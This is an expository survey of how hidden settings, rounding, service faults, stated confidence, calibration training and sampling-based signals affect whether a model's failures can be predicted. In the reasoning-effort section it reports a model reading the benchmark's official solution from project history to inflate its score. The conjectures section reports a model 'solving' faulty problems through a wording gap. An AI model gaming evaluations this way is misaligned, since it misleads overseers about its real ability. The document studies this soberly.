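Users of many reasoning models cannot set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request to a reasoning model includes a temperature, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. A developer's log could therefore record "temperature 0" for a model that was sampling at a different temperature.

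### Reasoning effort

Many current models have an effort setting instead, which controls how much they reason before answering and, for agents, how much they plan and check. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved.

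Each of the eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest effort setting that it had solved at its lowest. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so these reversals don't prove that the extra effort did harm. When Sun and colleagues ran another set of tasks four times, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

Some of the gains from effort were not real either. On one programming benchmark, the files included the project's history, which could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

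The effect also varies between models. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. More thinking does not help much if the model has misread the image. On the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), going from no reasoning to extra high effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost.

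Very high effort can also use up the whole token budget. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five effort levels. At the highest level, it used 128,000 tokens for thinking and returned no image. This was one attempt, but Willison had seen the same failure with Claude Opus 5.5.

Unlike temperature, the amount of reasoning can vary from query to query within one deployment, so it could help predict individual failures. However, *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models at medium effort and found a negative correlation (−0.75) between thinking tokens and success. Weaker models used almost as many thinking tokens on easy tasks as on hard ones, so the length of their reasoning is a poor indicator of a task's difficulty.

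### Rounding errors

Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, then 1, gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

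*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this changes answers. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer setup. On another, "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word on each setup, and the two answers diverged from there.

Researchers ran four small models on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). For one reasoning model, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems, across these combinations. This variation disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers.

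Rounding makes results less repeatable, but these experiments give no reason to think it makes a model worse on average. Roig compared seven models on Nvidia and AMD hardware at temperature 0, and average accuracy differed by less than one point. Another model, DeepSeek V3.1, was the exception: at 32,000 tokens, it fabricated 6% of the time on one platform and 14% on the other. Roig suspects the two platforms had different versions of the software that runs the model.

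### Faults in the service

Software faults can make a model worse for many users at once. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests sent to the wrong servers, outputs with odd characters or broken code, and a fault that made the system choose worse responses too often. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

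A second wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to its coding product and related tools:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on 7 April.
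- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final response. It withdrew this instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

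Unlike fatigue, which a break relieves, the idle-session bug made the work worse after a break. Any user could have observed the warning condition, an idle hour, but nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to suspect it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

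### What an outside user can observe

| Condition | Visible to an outside user | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | The values in the user's own requests | Whether the service applies them |
| Reasoning effort | The selected level, and often the number of tokens billed | How much of the reasoning was useful |
| Precision, hardware and batch size | Different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 | The cause of the difference |
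| Serving faults | Odd characters, broken code, or falling scores on a regular test | The fault itself, unless the company reports it |

Outsiders can detect some hidden changes by sending the same prompt repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so a statistical test compares their averages from two periods. In tests on five small models, the method distinguished deliberately altered copies from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.92. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

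They then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts whose output changes greatly when the model changes slightly, and monitors those.

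A detected change may be harmless. *AgentProv* (2026) found that tests based on a model's text can wrongly indicate that an honest provider has swapped the model when the provider has only added its own hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers also change temperature, truncation and repetition penalties without documenting the changes.

To find out whether quality has fallen, a user has to rerun a large, fixed set of tasks with known answers. Anthropic's word limit passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a drop in quality. If 10% of tasks change from success to failure or the reverse between two runs, a user needs about 440 tasks for a drop of 3 percentage points to exceed two standard errors.

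## Confidence the model reports about itself

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities or internal activations can still ask the model how likely it is to be right. The reply is called *stated confidence*. Asking works with almost any model, takes little compute, and gives a separate value for each task. A low value would be a useful warning condition if models gave low values mainly when they were about to fail.

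### Ways of asking

The timing of the question determines what the reply is good for.

| When | Typical question | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | How likely are you to solve this? | Whether to attempt the task |
| During the attempt | How likely is this attempt to succeed? | Whether to continue |
| After the attempt | How likely is this answer to be right? | Whether to check the answer before using it |

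A reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it replies, so it is hard to get a true advance forecast from one. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched reasoning off when they asked models for forecasts on short programming tasks.

A model can report its confidence as a number or a word. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to report its confidence in several formats. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. Using only three words leaves many answers tied, which limits how well they can be ranked. On other subjects, the probabilities still ranked answers better than the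 words did but were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 compared with 0.24.

Asking a model for its confidence several times and averaging the replies removes some of the randomness, but not a bias that all the replies share. *Blind Spots* (2026) does this before each command-line task, with five separate requests that contain only the task instruction. When the model is asked again within one conversation, its earlier reply is part of the context. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), the stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed mostly with the number of turns and not with the evidence.

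### Early findings

The first results were fairly encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own proposed answers, asked whether each was true, and measured the probability the models gave to the word "True". *Not One Belief* describes this measure as fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions. Kadavath's team also introduced P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, and found that models could predict which questions they would get right. That year, Lin, Hilton and Evans also trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words.

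Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on human feedback, as chatbots are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the confidence these models stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but was still too high when the researchers simply asked for it. Having the model consider several possible answers first helped. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many prompts and ways of combining repeated samples, and none removed the miscalibration. They also found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated, so one might have expected later models not to have the problem.

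### One hundred open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on much harder problems. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved spaces. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model could include only problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave a probability for each one.

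The model then worked on the problems for about three weeks, using web search, computation and several copies of itself in parallel. The proof checker Lean verified its solutions. Khaitan and colleagues kept 87 problems after dropping eight that had been solved before the forecasts and five with faulty statements. The model had "solved" two of the faulty problems through a gap in the wording.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
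|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model settled nine open conjectures, but its forecasts implied that it would settle about 54. On average, it forecast a 0.617 chance of success, while its actual success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 for every problem. A constant forecast of 0.103 would have scored about 0.09, although nobody knew the success rate in advance.

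Most of the error comes from uniform overestimation. The squared gap between the average forecast and the success rate, 0.514², accounts for 0.264 of the 0.351 Brier score. Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.087, slightly better than the constant forecast.

The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated 0.75 or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

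The evidence for the ranking is weak because it rests on nine successes. If the ratings had contained no information, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 17 would have occurred about 7% of the time. The standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10. The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

The model's choice of problems also affects the results. If its estimates contain random errors, a problem is more likely to pass the 50% cutoff when the model overestimates its chances, so the list will contain too many overestimates even if the model is unbiased on average. This could explain part of the gap. The cutoff may also have made the ranking look worse, because it removed the problems that the model correctly rated as hopeless. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a nearly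 complete proof. The problem it rated highest, at 0.90, depended on a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

### Tests with known answers

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) covers more models and much easier questions. Its 200 original multiple-choice questions, which are kept private, cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and gave a probability with each answer.

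Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so its actual score shows that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But the four kinds of question differ greatly in difficulty, and a model can score well by recognising that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable, which is useful but much easier than noticing a slip in a calculation.

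*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audits models on tasks closer to office work. Sánchez built a folder of invented financial documents and wrote 41 questions, each meant to require two to five linked look-ups. Six models searched the folder with software tools and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. The next table shows results for two of the models with the full folder.

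| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 0 | – | 6 | 17% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 33% | 26 | 65% |
| 90–100 | 118 | 81% | 81 | 89% |

For answers in the bottom row, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time across both conditions. Fable 5 stated 93.5% and was right 89% of the time. Most of Fable 5's wrong answers had a stated confidence below 90%. If answers in the same row count as ties, stated confidence predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

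These figures come from a small set of questions, and the grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as a date in a different format. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but this fell to about half after Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading.

Overconfidence also depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a gap of only 0.1 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy at spotting such portraits. Some current models understate their chances. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17.5% and was right 27.0% of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon was overconfident, stating 23.0% and being right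 16.7% of the time.

### Why a pile-up near 100% spoils the ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers illustrate a common problem. When a model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence, the right and wrong answers in that pile are tied. Let a be the share of failures in the pile and b the share of successes in it. At best, a failure outside the pile ranks as riskier than every success. A failure inside the pile ties with the successes there, and ranks as safer than any success outside it. Therefore

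highest possible AUROC = 1 − a × (1 − b/2)

With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or more for 22 of its 26 wrong answers and 96 of its 97 right ones. If all of these answers are treated as tied, the AUROC can't exceed 0.57. With only the relevant documents, all 123 answers had a confidence of 90% or more, which lowers the limit to 0.50. This clustering matters less if small differences in confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would rank them perfectly.

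Larger tests show the same pattern. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. An alarm for confidence below 0.9 would flag the other 12% of decisions and catch 31% of the errors. That is better than checking the same number of decisions at random, but it would miss most of the errors.

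Round-number thresholds also work poorly when confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models mark students' science answers. When they pooled stated confidence with a score based on token probabilities, 86% of the values were above 0.8 and under 1% were below 0.2, so an alarm set at 0.5 would rarely go off. They recommend setting the threshold relative to the scores a particular model produces, for example by flagging its lowest tenth.

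A threshold chosen this way is unlikely to suit another model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess an author's age. Their average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, so confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was right more often when it reported higher confidence, and the relationship was weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence on their wrong answers.

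### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent's forecast of its own success could save more work than a forecast about a single answer, because a failed task may waste hours. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model, which could read the files but not run code, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. In one version of the final review, it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

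| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Their forecasts before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly more accurately than their reviews of the finished work did, although the forecasts used less information. With 100 tasks, the differences are within the margin of error, but the forecasts did better for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible-looking solution raises a model's confidence. In one task, the estimate beforehand was 45% because of uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model reviewed the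 finished code, which failed.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. The estimates fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded than in those that failed, so the drop was a false warning that might lead an operator to stop the agent.

Barkan and colleagues had ten models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate their chances of success after every step of a programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step.

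Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model a series of nine small programming jobs, half of which were beyond its ability. The model could accept or decline each job, earning a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. It was told the outcome of each job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it accepted fewer jobs, but even it kept overestimating its chances and got no better at telling which jobs it could do.

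A model's stated confidence predicts failure much better at the end of a long search than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five large open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions, and the models stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.85, higher than for any measure based on token probabilities. It was at most 0.60 halfway through the search and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through.

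Part of the reason is that agents change direction. On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent later abandons it. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than interrupting runs early.

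The figure may be higher here (0.85) than for the programming reviews (0.51 to 0.58) because a model can recognise a failed search more easily than faulty code. An agent that has searched for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador can see whether its candidate fits all the clues. The long failed searches that Xia and colleagues studied often ended with the agent admitting that its candidate did not fit. Faulty code, by contrast, can look like working code until someone runs the tests.

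### Why models overstate their confidence

One explanation is that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely in future. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0.

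This explains why models guess, but not directly why they state 98% confidence. The reward ignores stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate as the model's answers change. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on one set of questions. On six other sets, its accuracy hardly changed but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that training on human feedback also raises stated confidence.

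Another explanation is that a model's internal values contain better information about its chance of being right than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy on a question and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe is a set of weights on the model's internal values, which defines a direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The accuracy signal exists inside the model, but stated confidence seems to come mostly from something else. In Goel and colleagues' experiment with corrupted arithmetic, a probe detected the corruption almost perfectly, while stated confidence acted as a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible.

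How the model was asked for its confidence also made a difference. Miao and Ungar found the direction from the model's average internal values at low confidence to those at high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate request, although the comparison concerns internal directions in small models and doesn't measure how much the ranking would improve.

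Stated confidence loses more information in some models than in others. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence and up to 0.84 for a probe. But for a model trained to forecast events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports about 0.76 for both. The probe's only advantage was better calibration. When that model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. In such a case, the probe ranks predictions no better than stated confidence does, so correcting the stated numbers is enough.

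### Recalibration on past outcomes

Correcting the numbers requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. A common method, *Platt scaling*, fits two constants A and B to the record so that

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × stated confidence + B)))

For GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its own code, Kaddour and colleagues found that this correction lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking the model to look for bugs lowered it only to 0.30 and more than doubled the cost of each review. But as long as A is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected forecasts would mostly be close to 35%, the overall success rate. They would accurately reflect how weakly the model's confidence predicts success, but they would rarely identify a task to avoid.

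The record also has to come from the same model and the same kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points on the financial documents but hardly at all on the portraits, and its Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points on the conjectures. A correction learned from any one of these would be badly wrong on the others. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the data set explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among specialised judging models, and the choice of model explained only 15%.

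### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also include stated confidence in the reward. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability, and the Brier score has this property. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward. If q is the stated confidence, then

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

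If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, and that maximum is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. Because p² increases with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can give a model a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

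The Brier version worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. Compared with ordinary training, the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On the six other sets of questions, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. An average calibration error of 21 points is still large, and unfamiliar questions are most likely to come up when a monitor is in actual use.

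Wang and colleagues found that, before this kind of training, the three small models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. This hinders training because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so a confidence value that it almost never states stays rare, even if it would be the right one. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve during training. The model mostly switched from stating one common confidence value to stating another.

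Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of values first. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set the target confidence for each answer to

target = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, which keeps the average target at 20%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value. This preparation raised the AUROC after reinforcement learning from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects, and lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.31 to 0.18. The untrained model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.72, so the original method had improved the ranking on these final tests after all.

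In Cacioli's experiment, training a small model almost entirely on examples of high confidence made its stated confidence a worse predictor of whether it was right. The preregistered plan was to take confidence values from ten repeated answers per question, but to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.77. The model then stated either 5% or 95% confidence in nearly every case, and it was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. This second attempt was not part of the plan, so it needs to be repeated.

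*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tests how well the confidence an agent reports at each step predicts the outcome of the whole task. Training a small model on recorded runs raised its AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments (two text-based worlds and an online shop). However, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, doing better than the trained confidence in the two text worlds and worse in the shop. Some of the improvement from training remained after Hathidara controlled for both factors.

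Hathidara then trained the agent on several of its own live attempts at each task, which allowed comparison of successes and failures on the same task. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could identify tasks it was likely to fail. It was much weaker at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, though it showed some early signs of this ability in one of the text worlds.

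## Token probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

A model's stated confidence is just more text it generates. Software can also estimate the risk of failure from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, from how much its answer changes when it tries again, or from its activations. These methods require different levels of access to the model and different amounts of computation.

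| Signal | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Repeated answers | Only the text | Usually 5 to 15 answers instead of one |
| Internal states | The model's activations, so usually an open-weight model | Very little per answer, but someone has to label examples first |

### Token probabilities early and late in an answer

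Perplexity averages over a whole answer. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked whether some parts of a reasoned answer predict errors better than others. They had eight models solve problems in mathematics, science and programming, and recorded five measures at every token, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, or over all the reasoning up to the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the answer would be wrong.

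The classifier's score is its PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the alarm's average precision as its threshold drops and it catches more failures. Random guessing scores the failure rate instead of 0.5, so PR-AUC values are comparable only within the same model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | First 128 tokens | First 256 | First 512 | All the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
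| Gemma 4 31B, programming | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, science | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.376 | 0.462 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 0.427 | 0.465 | 0.442 | 0.517 |

In the first two rows, the signal peaks early and then gets weaker. Thoria and colleagues call this *committed failure*, because they think the model settles on a wrong approach early and then follows it without much doubt. In the last two rows, the full reasoning is the best predictor, which they call *persistent uncertainty*. Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, they classified 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. (One of the original 20 combinations counts four times because they split it by difficulty.)

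If failures are committed, a monitor can check the first few hundred tokens and stop a bad run early, but this check misses much of the signal when uncertainty builds to the end. For GPT-4o on mathematics, looking only at the first 128 tokens would lower PR-AUC from 0.545 to 0.376. The type of failure depends on the task as well as the model, since GPT-4o's failures on science questions fell narrowly into the committed group.

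The evidence for separating committed cases from persistent ones is weak. The early window was significantly better than the full reasoning in only 3 of the 14 committed cases, and the average advantage was 0.013. All 14 differences were positive, but Thoria and colleagues defined the group that way, so this doesn't test the split. Choosing the best of up to six windows also makes a positive difference more likely even when there is no real effect. The early window was also very slightly ahead in three of the nine persistent cases.

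Averaging may also explain part of the early peak, because it dilutes an early difference over a long run, as it hides a strange question in a long prompt. A classifier that kept the windows separate could still use the early information. Each model answered each question only once in this analysis, so the classifier may mostly have recognised hard questions, as Bulut's did.

Limited access to token probabilities is a practical obstacle. Thoria and colleagues could not test Claude because its interface returned no token probabilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only the top 20 at each position.

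### Grouping answers by meaning

Someone who gets only the text can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known measure of agreement is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software samples ten answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

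semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c)

One of their examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D, and one names a different protein. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. If all ten answers named G12C, the semantic entropy would be 0, however differently they were worded. If no two answers had the same wording, entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 3.32 bits in both cases, so it would not show whether the answers agreed in meaning.

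The original version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but counting answers without the weights worked about as well. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.687.

The software that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. When a model answered that a television service launched "in 1998" and then "on 1 October 1998", the software counted these as different meanings and wrongly reported that the model was uncertain. Long texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person will cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, turned each claim into questions, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times.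 This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses the same measure to decide when to call a larger model. In one multiple-choice question, the small model chose D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The system passed the question to the larger model, which correctly answered B. A model that gave D a probability near 1 would have repeated it in almost every ordinary sample, so the samples probably came from different settings.

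### An audit of a model on a phone or laptop

Pandey and colleagues audited Apple's on-device model and found that it made up answers to 69% of questions with a false premise. They also looked for a signal that could have exposed the errors. Developers who use this model can't see its token probabilities or activations. Its stated confidence didn't help, because it averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions whether the answers were right or wrong. A classifier using 15 visible features of the confident answers, such as length, readability and hedging, separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.55.

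They then compared several signals on trivia questions and school mathematics.

| Signal | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Hedging in the reasoning, combined with stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement among repeated answers beat the best single-run signal by 0.194 on trivia and by 0.108 on mathematics. Response length did no better than chance on trivia, where a short factual answer is about as long when it is wrong as when it is right. Length was moderately useful on mathematics, probably because harder problems lead to longer reasoning.

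Pandey and colleagues also tried withholding an answer when the five samples disagreed. On 76 questions with a false premise, confident fabrications fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, the model alone gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the filter, it answered only 29 questions (28.2%), 24 of them correctly, so accuracy on answered questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. The filter removed 54 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, which is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with questions about medication.

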